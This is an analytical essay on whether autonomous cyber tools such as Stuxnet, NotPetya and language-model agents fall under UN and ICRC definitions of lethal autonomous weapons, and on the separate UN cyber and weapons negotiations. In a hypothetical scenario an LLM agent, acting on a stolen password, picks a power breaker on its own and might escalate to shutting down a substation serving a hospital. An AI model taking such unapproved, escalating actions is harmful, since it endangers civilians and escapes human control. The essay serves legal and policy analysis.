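# Whether autonomous cyber capabilities belong in the lethal autonomous weapons debate

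## Autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the rules that cover each

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These UN talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and delegates have almost always had physical weapons in mind. But armed forces and intelligence services also use software that breaks into computers and disrupts them, and some of it runs for months without a person directing each step. Whether rules meant for drones and guns should cover that software depends partly on what the weapons and the software each do after a person activates them.

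### A gun and a drone

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire and then assess whether it destroyed the target, all without human help. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, enough to empty its magazine in about twenty seconds. A sailor has no time to approve each burst against an incoming missile, so people keep looser control by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic, and a supervisor can normally stop it.

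A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target and crashes into it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars. Its crew programs a route and a patrol area before launch. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes what happens next. The drone flies to the area alone and listens for radar signals, for several hours if necessary. When it detects one, it compares the signal with a stored library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone attacks. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises the weapon as "fully autonomous" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025).

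In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models of loitering munition and found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as having a human operator who authorises the strike and can call it off. They treat Harpy as the exception, and add that nobody outside the armed forces concerned seems to know whether it has been used in its autonomous mode.

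The library of radar signals is an example of a target profile, the generalised description that an autonomous weapon matches against what it senses. Most of the legal worry comes from the use of this profile. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that the person who activates such a weapon approves a description but does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know when or where it will strike. The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the organisation treats a landmine, which goes off when someone steps on it, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. But a missile that merely steers itself to a target someone has already picked falls outside the definition, because only its navigation is autonomous.

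### Two programs that ran on their own

A cyber operation usually has two parts: intrusion, which means gaining and keeping access to a computer system, and effects, which are the disruption, alteration or destruction that may follow. Many operations stop at intrusion because the intruder wants to read files and stay unnoticed. Ordinarily, a person directs the operation throughout, reading the result of each command before typing the next. Stuxnet and NotPetya, probably the two best-known destructive programs, worked without a person directing them in this way.

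The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, by changing the speed at which they spun. Press reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. The computers that program industrial controllers seldom connect to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers could not count on controlling it once it was inside. They therefore built everything it needed for the sabotage into the program itself. It could fetch updates from a server when it found a connection. When it did not, it carried on from local files, according to the *Follow-up Analysis Report on the Stuxnet Worm* by the Chinese security firm Antiy. Copies on the same network also passed newer versions to one another.

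Stuxnet copied itself through local networks and on removable drives, so nobody picked the individual machines. On each new machine it checked for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. If it found Step 7, it checked whether the controllers ran a particular arrangement of motor drives at particular frequencies. Only a match triggered the sabotage, and the code then monitored the machinery for days before altering the speeds and hid its changes from the plant's engineers. Its programmers had fixed everything else in advance: the description of the target, the damage to do, and a date after which the program would stop spreading. The security firm Symantec reconstructed much of this from the code alone, and its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) describes its account of how the attack unfolded as speculation from technical features. The checks themselves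 are in the code, so they are more certain than the account of who carried what into the plant.

NotPetya had no comparable check. On 27 June 2017 attackers distributed it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya spread to neighbouring machines by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing. It also collected passwords from memory and tried them on those machines, which let it into some where the flaw had already been fixed. After a delay it restarted the computer and encrypted the index used to locate files on the disk. It then displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files.

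NotPetya's code therefore determined only how it spread, including which neighbouring computers to target, which password or exploit to use, and how to adjust if it detected certain antivirus products. It did not check who owned a computer or which country it was in, so it could infect any multinational with a Ukrainian office on its internal network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, the American drug maker Merck lost production, and the White House assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion.

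Stuxnet escaped, as NotPetya did, and reached roughly 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. The difference is that Stuxnet did no physical damage on nearly all of them, because they did not match its target profile. A narrow target profile can therefore confine the effects of software even when the program spreads widely, whereas a Harpy that strays from its patrol area is more directly dangerous.

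### Automation, autonomy and language-model agents

People in this debate use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, sometimes for political reasons, since "automated" sounds more familiar and predictable. Bode and Watts report that, in technical usage, an automated system runs through a fixed sequence (when A happens, do B), while an autonomous system takes in information about its surroundings and can choose between several courses of action to finish its task. They doubt that anyone can draw the line cleanly. Stuxnet shows the difficulty, because each of its checks was a simple rule, but together the rules let the program find one plant's machinery without help.

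Defensive software raises the same difficulty. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2017 that network defences already respond to threats faster than a person can observe. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, she asked at what point such an "automated" response becomes autonomous, but did not offer a threshold. Her examples included a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had seconds to find and patch flaws in their own software while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'.

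A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps. Such software hardly existed when Vignard wrote. A person supplies the goal, such as gaining access to a certain database. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gives up. Stuxnet's developers could have drawn their whole program as a flow chart before releasing it, but nobody can do this for an agent because the model produces the branches as it runs, and two runs from the same starting point may take different routes.

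An autonomous cyber capability is software that, once launched, chooses and carries out steps of a cyber operation without a human deciding each one. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both a worm with twenty fixed rules and an agent that improvises, so an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its framework treaty sets out general provisions, and its five protocols cover particular types of weapons or their effects. Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II restricts mines and booby-traps, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Protocol V covers unexploded munitions left after a war. The convention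 looked like a natural place to address autonomous weapons because a rule on them could become a sixth protocol.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN delegates, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch stressed that these include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. He chairs the Group of Governmental Experts that has conducted the Geneva talks since 2017, after three years of informal meetings. The group's mandate was to formulate, "by consensus", a set of elements of a possible instrument, and it left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

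Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as an objection. A state may dislike half the text and still join the consensus, putting its reservations on record. But a single state can block agreement, and others that share its objection can stay silent. In den Bosch defends this slow process, arguing that a quick agreement would have little support from the states with significant armed forces.

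States frustrated with the CCW have negotiated treaties outside it before. When the CCW could not produce a full ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, Canada invited willing governments to a separate process, which led to the 1997 treaty banning them. Norway later did much the same for cluster munitions. Those treaties are stricter than anything the CCW would have produced, but several of the largest military powers have never joined them. States now face the same choice over autonomous weapons, because the CCW parties' conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

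### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight, binds anyone who uses a weapon in an armed conflict, with or without a new protocol. The CCW protocols mostly cover particular kinds of object, such as blinding lasers, but the central duties of IHL concern conduct and apply regardless of the means used.

Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, but a truck that carries troops in the morning may carry a fleeing family that night. The ICRC argues that a weapon working from a stored profile will cope badly with targets whose status can change. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC counts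 indirect harm that a commander could reasonably foresee, which matters for attacks on networks because a failure in one system tends to bring down others. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people, and a machine cannot fulfill them. The ICRC concludes that a commander must make the legal assessment when activating an autonomous weapon, and that it must cover every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation. This is demanding but conceivable for a gun that defends a ship at sea. It is hard to see how anyone could do it for a program built like NotPetya, because the people who released NotPetya could not have listed the networks it would reach and had no way to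 call it back.

Most of these rules apply to an "attack", which a 1977 treaty defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but states disagree about which cyber operations qualify. Israel counts operations expected to cause physical damage or injury, while France also counts those that stop equipment from doing its job, even temporarily. On the narrower reading, most of the three duties might not apply to software that wipes an enemy's computers without physically damaging anything, however autonomous the software was.

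### Definition, forum and human control

People who argue about whether cyber capabilities belong in the autonomous weapons debate are often answering different questions.

Whether an autonomous cyber capability is an autonomous weapon system depends on what counts as a weapon, what it means to select and engage a target, and how far the word "lethal" is meant to narrow the category.

Whether the Geneva talks are the right forum for autonomous cyber capabilities depends on mandates, voting rules and who takes part. Since 2004, states have discussed their conduct in cyberspace in separate bodies under the UN General Assembly, which have affirmed that international law applies there and recommended norms of responsible behaviour. Vignard found almost no overlap between the experts and diplomats who attended those meetings and those who attended the CCW.

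States at the Geneva talks have spent years discussing the demand that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. Campaigners call this meaningful human control, while the draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One can ask whether the same demand should apply to cyber operations, wherever states end up governing them.

A legal adviser writing a foreign ministry's position on programs like Stuxnet may well decide that Stuxnet fits the definition, because people activated it, it matched machinery against a stored description, and it did physical damage with no further human decision. She may still advise her minister to keep the subject out of the Geneva talks, because under the consensus rule one more contested topic could prevent agreement on a text that is already in trouble. She may also want her own government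 to require that a named commander approve the target description and an expiry date before anyone releases such a program. These three positions are consistent, and a colleague who thinks that code is never a weapon could still agree with the third, since the reason for requiring a commander's approval is the damage the program may do.

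## Whether autonomous cyber capabilities fit the definition of an autonomous weapon

No treaty in force defines an autonomous weapon system, so a legal adviser assessing whether a program like Stuxnet is one must look elsewhere for a definition. A paragraph in the set of elements that the Geneva talks adopted in September 2026 comes closest to an agreed wording. Diplomats call the paragraph a "working characterisation" to avoid presenting it as a final legal definition. The ICRC's own definition resembles the UN text but is more specific about how a weapon finds its target.

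### The UN text and how it changed in 2026

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, in its version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components and at least one weapon. The system must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, with no human operator intervening while it carries out these tasks. Under clause A, a system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. Under clause B, it still counts if someone uses it without killing anybody, for example to destroy an object. Clause C lets states change the description later and exclude some types of system. The paragraph also began with a phrase in square brackets that limited it to the scope of the CCW. Diplomats put such brackets around disputed words.

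The chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised version on 5 June 2026. The South African delegate read out its opening sentence on 31 August, with one extra word that South Africa wanted, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The revision removed the brackets around the CCW limit, so the limit now stood. It moved "functionally integrated" so that the phrase described only the technological components, and changed the reference to an operator to "a human operating the system". The most important change for software was a new exception in clause A, which excluded a system from the category when the people who plan or carry out the attack had themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

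In the last week of talks, the chair made further changes. He replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together", because delegations understood the old phrase differently, and proposed adding "with lethal force" after "engage a target". On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), he read several understandings into the record, which are reproduced in the United Nations transcript of that session. The description now depended on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered basing it on the purpose for which the system was designed, but did not adopt the idea. The chair's statement quotes only fragments of the paragraph and does not mention lethal force, so it does not show whether those words were kept.

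### Components that operate together, and one or more weapons

Software easily meets the requirement that several components work as one system. Mexico defended "functionally integrated", arguing that the parts need not be in one physical object. Pakistan accepted "operate together" on the understanding that it covers parts in separate units, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 31 August. Bangladesh worried that the new wording might leave it unclear whether networked systems are covered. But on Mexico's or Pakistan's reading, a language-model agent counts as one system even if its model runs in one country's data centre, it sends commands from a rented server elsewhere, and the damage happens on a third machine.

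The harder requirement is that at least one of the parts is a weapon, a term the draft does not define. The December version says that IHL governs all weapons, means and methods of warfare "regardless of the technology used", which supports applying the law to cyber operations in wartime. But that sentence lists means and methods alongside weapons, so a program could come under IHL as a means of warfare without being a weapon. The chair also removed the reference to technology on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some rules concern specific weapon systems and do not apply outside that context. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) calls Stuxnet arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, but adds that this depends on the meaning of "weapon".

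On the broadest view, a weapon is whatever a belligerent uses to injure people or break things, and Stuxnet was one because it broke centrifuges. It did so through the centrifuges' own motors, using commands of a kind that their controllers carry out every day, whereas a shell carries its own explosive. That difference is a weak reason to deny that a program is a weapon when its whole purpose is damage, since the plant lost its machines either way. A stronger objection to the broad view is that an ordinary remote-administration tool can also break machinery, and hardly anyone would call it a weapon while a technician is using it for repairs.

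Restricting "weapon" to things built to do harm would solve this, but it would leave unclear whether language-model agents qualify. A drone's warhead is easy to distinguish from its sensors and processor. Stuxnet's sabotage code was also separate from the code that spread it, and could plausibly be the "weapon" in the combination. An agent may have no such part. Once inside a control system, it can open a circuit breaker with the same command an engineer would use. There are then technological components but no weapon, unless the whole agent counts as one. That raises a separate problem, because people built the underlying models for many other tasks.

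### Identify, select and engage

Software can identify and select targets, as Stuxnet did. NotPetya's criteria were much cruder, but the ICRC considers even a landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, so crude criteria do not exclude a system from the category. South Africa proposed requiring a system to "positively identify" its target, to add certainty and reliability. NotPetya would have failed that test, but the chair left the word "positively" out of the revision he showed delegates the same afternoon.

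The word "target" is ambiguous in cyber operations in a way that it rarely is with drones. Hackers use it for every machine they break into, including those they only pass through, while military lawyers use it for the object of the attack. An agent may pick forty machines to break into on its way to the one its operator named, so whether it "selects targets" depends on which meaning applies.

"Engage" is harder to apply, because the UN text does not define it. The ICRC equates engaging a target with applying force to it, and on that reading intrusion alone is not engagement. Ireland's delegate observed on 31 August that some "non-kinetic targeting", such as the use of surveillance assets, involves no force, which is consistent with the ICRC's reading. It is less clear which effects of a cyber operation count as force. Spinning a centrifuge until it breaks is close to what a bomb does. Encrypting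 a disk's index stops a computer from working without breaking any part of it, and opening a circuit breaker also breaks nothing and may be easy to reverse a minute later.

Delegates came close to settling this question when they debated the phrase "with lethal force". Brazil proposed replacing "lethal" with "physical" to exclude systems that armed forces use in war but that do not necessarily have kinetic or physical effects. That wording would still cover Stuxnet, but probably not a program that only scrambles data. Switzerland preferred "with force", and the United States was open to that. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair ended the day doubtful about "physical force" and saw a choice between "with lethal force" and "with force". Of the three phrases, "with force" would least help a lawyer decide whether software is covered, since "force" could mean a physical blow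 or any harmful interference. Ukraine argued against opening a discussion of what kind of force the text meant.

### Operating without a human

Software most easily meets the requirement to work without human intervention, which is almost the definition of an autonomous cyber capability. An agent that has to wait for a person's approval before it changes or deletes anything would not meet it. But the operator may be able to turn the approval step off, and the chair stated on 4 September, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A naval gun with an automatic mode is capable of engaging without human intervention even when its crew fires it by hand. The same is true of an agent whose operator could turn off the approval step but has left it on.

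Read literally, the capability test would cover a wide range of software. Hardware limits what a physical system can do, so a reconnaissance drone without a warhead cannot blow anything up, whatever its operator tells it. A software agent's capabilities depend mostly on its access and instructions. With administrator rights on a server, it can delete files as easily as copy them, so an agent sent only to read files is "capable of" much more. It is hard to believe that states meant to include wartime espionage this way. The requirement of a weapon probably excludes such an agent, which makes the definition depend even more on the word "weapon", which the text does not define.

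### Who chose the target

Clause A by itself supports including software. Stuxnet's makers specified in advance what the target looked like, and under the December text that does not remove a system from the category. The specific-target exception could still exclude Stuxnet. On 4 September the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system itself chooses what to engage is not such a grouping. The category therefore includes a drone sent to look for tanks in a valley, but not one sent after a particular column of tanks.

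Nobody picked NotPetya's victims individually, so the exception does not apply to it. Stuxnet is harder to classify. Its code described the kind of plant to attack, which looks like a class of targets, but the description was so narrow that its makers presumably had one plant in mind. One could say that they chose the target and used the description as a kind of address. Treating it as a class seems better, because the program did the matching on every machine it reached and no person checked the result. The opposite reading still has some basis, because the exception is meant to leave out weapons whose users have really decided what to hit, and Stuxnet's makers had decided more about their target than most users do.

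States also disagreed about timing. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates. To address systems that lie dormant after someone has set their targets, the chair proposed that the exception should apply only if personnel had also determined "the moment of engagement". Singapore and India objected that nobody knows exactly when many existing weapons will strike, and that the control measures elsewhere in the text already cover duration. Türkiye feared that loitering munitions would now count as LAWS even when a human had designated the target. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The chair's later statement contains none of the three phrases.

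This matters for cyber operations because intruders can place a program on a network and leave it dormant until a war starts. If the exception requires people to choose the timing as well, it does not cover Stuxnet, whose code monitored the machinery for days and began the sabotage when its programmed conditions were met.

### The word "lethal" and later exclusions

Nobody has shown that Stuxnet or NotPetya killed anyone, but that may not exclude them from the definition, because delegations read clause B differently. Australia thought that a system must be capable of lethal force, although a particular use of it need not kill. France said the text also covered systems designed to damage or destroy objects. When Senegal asked whether an autonomous system should be excluded merely because it has no lethal force, the chair answered that clause B includes it. A program that can only break machines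 therefore qualifies under France's reading but not Australia's.

China wanted to go further and cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", which would have excluded practically all software. The chair replied with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. He also offered a definition of "lethal force" from criminal law that includes any action a reasonable person would consider "likely to cause death or serious bodily injury". Cutting the power to an intensive-care ward could meet that definition even though no projectile is involved, but wiping an accounting department's computers could not.

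Even on the French view, it is unclear whether clause B covers an operation like NotPetya, because the clause refers to damaging or destroying "objects" and NotPetya's victims kept their hardware but lost the use of it. Israel and France have much the same dispute over what makes a cyber operation an "attack".

Clause C means that none of this binds anyone permanently. States could later agree to exclude software by name or to change the description so that it plainly includes software. Vignard recommended in 2017 that states start with a broad category, identify the troublesome systems within it, and then decide what to do about them. Governments that follow this advice can leave software in the category for now without committing to regulate it, and those that oppose including software have little reason to object yet, since they can ask for an exclusion when states negotiate something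 binding. Both groups can also read the description's silence about software as support for their position. Supporters of inclusion can cite Nigeria, which called the description technologically neutral, and Bulgaria, which called it "technology agnostic", although neither was talking about software.

### Only in armed conflict

The restriction to the scope of the CCW appears to have remained in place through the last week of talks. A week after the adoption, the chair presented the result to the convention's parties as a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The convention applies in wars between states and, for parties that accepted a 2001 amendment, in civil wars, but not in peacetime. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*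 (2026) adds that the final report refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law generally, and that it no longer refers to design and development.

The UN text's limit to armed conflict excludes much of what states do to each other's networks. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but neither of the governments blamed in press reports was openly at war with Iran at the time. The UN text would not have covered Stuxnet, even if it met every other part of the definition, unless the sabotage itself counted as the start of an armed conflict. NotPetya is different because Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict when it struck in 2017, although many of the companies it hit were in countries that had no part in the fighting.

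The limit can also mean that the text covers only part of an operation. If an intruder plants a program in a power company's network during peacetime and it activates during a war, only the activation falls within the text. France told delegates on 31 August that a system outside the characterisation must still comply with IHL, so there is no legal void. That is true in wartime, but IHL does not govern the peacetime intrusion, and a state that objects to it has to rely on other rules, such as those on sovereignty.

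### The ICRC's sensors

The ICRC's position paper also defines an autonomous weapon by what triggers its use of force. After a person activates the system, it uses force in response to information from its environment and based on a target profile. Sensors collect this information by measuring phenomena such as heat, movement, weight or electromagnetic signals.

There is a case for treating network data as a sensor reading. A network card measures physical changes in voltage, light or radio waves, and Harpy's receiver also works on radio signals. The list of phenomena begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive. The ICRC's main worry, that the user does not choose the particular object, applies to a worm at least as much as to a drone.

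But if any electrical signal counts, every computer has sensors and the phrase excludes nothing. Harpy also detects emissions that a radar must produce to work, whereas a program exploring a network mostly reads descriptions, such as a machine's name or software version, which an administrator typed in and may have got wrong or faked. This is a difference of degree, because decoy transmitters can fool a Harpy too. Stuxnet reduces the difference further because it checked the frequencies at which real motors ran, although it got them through the plant's own controllers. Network data can serve the same purpose as a sensor reading, but for most software, treating it as one stretches the ICRC's words. Stuxnet is the best candidate, and it also caused the kind of damage that one can readily call force.

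Software meets an older ICRC definition, which Vignard reproduced in her 2017 primer, more easily than the newer one. The older definition did not mention sensors, and it used "attack" to include acts that "neutralize, damage or destroy" a target. A program that switches off a radar neutralises it. The ICRC may or may not have intended to make the newer definition harder for software to meet.

### Earlier Dutch and French definitions

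Some governments proposed definitions before the UN text existed. The Dutch and French definitions in Vignard's primer do not mention cyber operations, but they would treat software very differently from each other. France's 2016 definition describes a platform that moves through a land, sea or air environment and fires a "lethal effector (bullet, missile, bomb, etc.)" without any human supervision. Vignard concluded that this definition does not apply to non-kinetic systems. A program also has no platform that moves in the ordinary sense.

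The Dutch definition of 2017 has no such physical requirement. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" when the attack, once under way, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". Vignard thought that very few physical systems would meet this condition, such as swarms or submersibles that operate without communications. NotPetya meets it better than almost any drone, because its makers could not recall it. An agent that takes its instructions from a server every few seconds does not meet it, because its operator can cut the connection. If code can be a weapon, the Dutch definition therefore covers the crude worm but not the more capable agent.

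### A radar and a civilian utility

An example shows how these difficulties combine. Suppose two states are at war and one wants to fly aircraft past an air-defence radar. That state's cyber unit proposes switching the radar off for forty minutes instead of bombing it. The radar gets its electricity from a civilian utility, over a line that also supplies 3,000 homes, a water-pumping station and a clinic. The radar also has a diesel generator, which the unit believes is broken.

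A commander approves the plan. The unit gives a language-model agent a stolen password belonging to one of the utility's maintenance contractors, and tells it to cut the power to the radar from 02:00 to 02:40 and then restore it. Nobody approves any further step. The agent logs in to the utility's office network and looks for a way into the separate network staff use to operate the switches. It finds an engineer's laptop connected to both.

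The agent now has to find the right circuit breaker. The utility's diagrams do not show a military site, so the agent compares maps, billing records and electricity use patterns, and picks the breaker that most probably feeds the hill. At 02:00 it sends the command to open that breaker. If this works, the radar loses power along with the homes, the pumping station and the clinic. If the breaker does not respond, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal, the obvious one being to shut down the whole substation, which supplies 20,000 homes and a hospital. If the generator works after all, the radar is back within a minute and only the civilians remain without power.

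The commander chose the radar, but the agent chose the breaker and might have chosen the substation instead. If the radar is the target, the specific-target exception applies and the agent is not a LAWS. If the target is the thing the agent acts on, the exception does not apply, because no person determined which breaker it would be. The commander's lawyer could compare the agent to the self-steering missile that the ICRC leaves outside its definition. That comparison works for the agent's path through the office network but not for its action on the breaker, which cuts off 3,000 homes, because a missile's steering has no such effect.

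Even then, the agent may not contain a weapon. It used a stolen password and a command that the utility's staff routinely give, and it broke nothing. Whether the power cut involves lethal force depends on what happens at the clinic, or at the hospital if the agent shuts down the substation. The agent relied mostly on records rather than sensors, although the electricity-use data began as physical measurements from meters.

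An agent that only copies files does not engage anything in the ordinary sense, even if a literal capability test might imply that it does. A tool that scans an enemy network and gives a person a list of systems to attack leaves that person to engage them. Australia said on 31 August that the UN text is not meant to cover decision-support systems that pass information to a LAWS, and the ICRC excludes such tools from the scope of its paper.

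The table assumes that each operation takes place in an armed conflict.

| Case | UN draft, December 2025 | UN text as the chair explained it, September 2026 | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that breaks machinery (Stuxnet) | Fits, if code can be a weapon and damage to machines is enough | Arguable: outside if its makers chose one specific plant | Closest fit: physical readings and physical damage |
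| Worm that disables computers (NotPetya) | Arguable: "weapon" and "engage" are both doubtful | Arguable for the same reasons; the exception does not apply | Probably outside: no physical readings, doubtful force |
| Agent that cuts a radar's power through a utility | Arguable: no distinct weapon and no damage | Outside if the target is the radar; arguable if it is the breaker | Probably outside: relies mostly on records, doubtful force |
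| Agent that only steals files | Outside | Outside, unless the mere ability to delete counts | Outside: no force |
| Tool that proposes targets to a person | Outside | Outside, if it cannot also attack | Outside: decision support |

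## How cyber was left out of the Geneva talks

The UN text arguably covers a program like Stuxnet, but the diplomats who negotiated it gave little sign of having software in mind. States had already been discussing cyber operations elsewhere in the UN for years before the first meeting on autonomous weapons.

### Two tracks up to 2017

In 1998 Russia sponsored a resolution on "information security" in the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that deals with disarmament. The Assembly later set up a series of expert groups on the subject, each called a Group of Governmental Experts, the same name as the Geneva body on autonomous weapons. The first met in 2004 and 2005 and could not agree on a report. The next three produced reports, the last in 2015, and the fifth failed in June 2017. According to Vignard, each group had only 15 to 25 member states, and no one else, including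 other governments, could attend even as an observer.

The weapons track began much later and more publicly. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report that campaigners used to push autonomous weapons up the international agenda. That year the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the decision quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Report on Activities* (2014), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, calls this the first multilateral meeting on "killer robots".

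After two more informal meetings, the parties decided in late 2016 to create the formal group that has met since 2017. They also noted that the risks cyber operations pose "in relation to LAWS" needed more attention, treating hacking as a danger to autonomous weapons rather than as a possible autonomous weapon itself.

By then the two tracks also differed in their participants and the issues they discussed. Campaigners, scientists and invited specialists took part in the Geneva meetings, where much of the discussion was about human control. Vignard found that the cyber groups had discussed neither human control nor Article 36, the treaty rule that requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful.

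### The autonomous weapons talks from 2024 to 2026

The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 gave it 30 days of formal meetings. In den Bosch introduced his rolling text at the second session of 2024, and support for turning it into a treaty grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the convention.

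The United States and Russia were unenthusiastic. On the last day, 4 September, diplomats still doubted that the group would agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair proposed suspending the meeting and "stopping the clock", and called delegates back at 7.30 that evening to finish the report, which they adopted by consensus.

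Delegations had to give up a good deal to reach agreement. The day before, the chair had removed a whole paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. According to the United Nations transcript, he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. France later listed subjects that the group had left for further work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits matter for language-model agents, which work out their own steps toward a goal.

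The report recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide what the group should do next. A United Nations transcript records the positions states took at a preparatory meeting a week later. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted to start negotiating. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument too, but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said it could support a negotiating mandate and would also work on one that everybody could accept. India preferred more deliberation, with states comparing how they applied the agreed elements at home. The United States asked for several years, more meeting time and expert subgroups, without committing to a treaty. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. Türkiye had told the group on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument,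 according to that day's United Nations transcript.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group has 2027 and 2028 to do this and, according to the legal news service Jurist, will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

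Most governments wanted more than this. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites the campaign's figures of 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Jurist cites a lower figure from the same campaign, with 98 states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The lower figure probably reflects what states said around the conference, whereas the higher one covers countries worldwide.

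### The cyber talks and their permanent successor

After the cyber experts failed to agree in 2017, the General Assembly created two bodies at the same time. The United States backed a sixth closed group, and Russia backed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. A second open-ended group followed in 2021 and adopted its last report, the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), on 11 July 2025.

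AI appears in that report as one security risk among several. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* lists it beside ransomware, cybercrime, quantum technology and cryptocurrencies, and describes the result as a watered-down text without concrete measures. Naming AI as a risk does not address who should approve the steps of an AI-run operation, which is roughly the question delegates in Geneva ask about weapons.

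The states reaffirmed that international law applies to cyberspace but put off the harder question of how it applies (ICT4Peace, 2026). International humanitarian law (IHL) was particularly contentious. At the final session, Mexico, Switzerland and Luxembourg argued for stronger humanitarian protections in cyber operations, while other delegations objected to applying IHL automatically, according to Digital Watch. Russia had objected in 2020, in comments on a draft by the first open-ended group, that IHL applies only in armed conflict and that information technologies did not then fit the definition of a weapon.

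Russia's second point would leave the Geneva talks with nothing to regulate. But few of the states that object to it have raised cyber weapons in Geneva. They have mostly wanted the cyber talks to confirm that existing law applies, which does not require deciding whether a program is a weapon.

Russia says in Geneva that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that no new rules are necessary, but in the cyber talks it has resisted the automatic application of IHL and asked for new treaties. The United States has been more consistent, preferring existing law to new binding rules in both forums.

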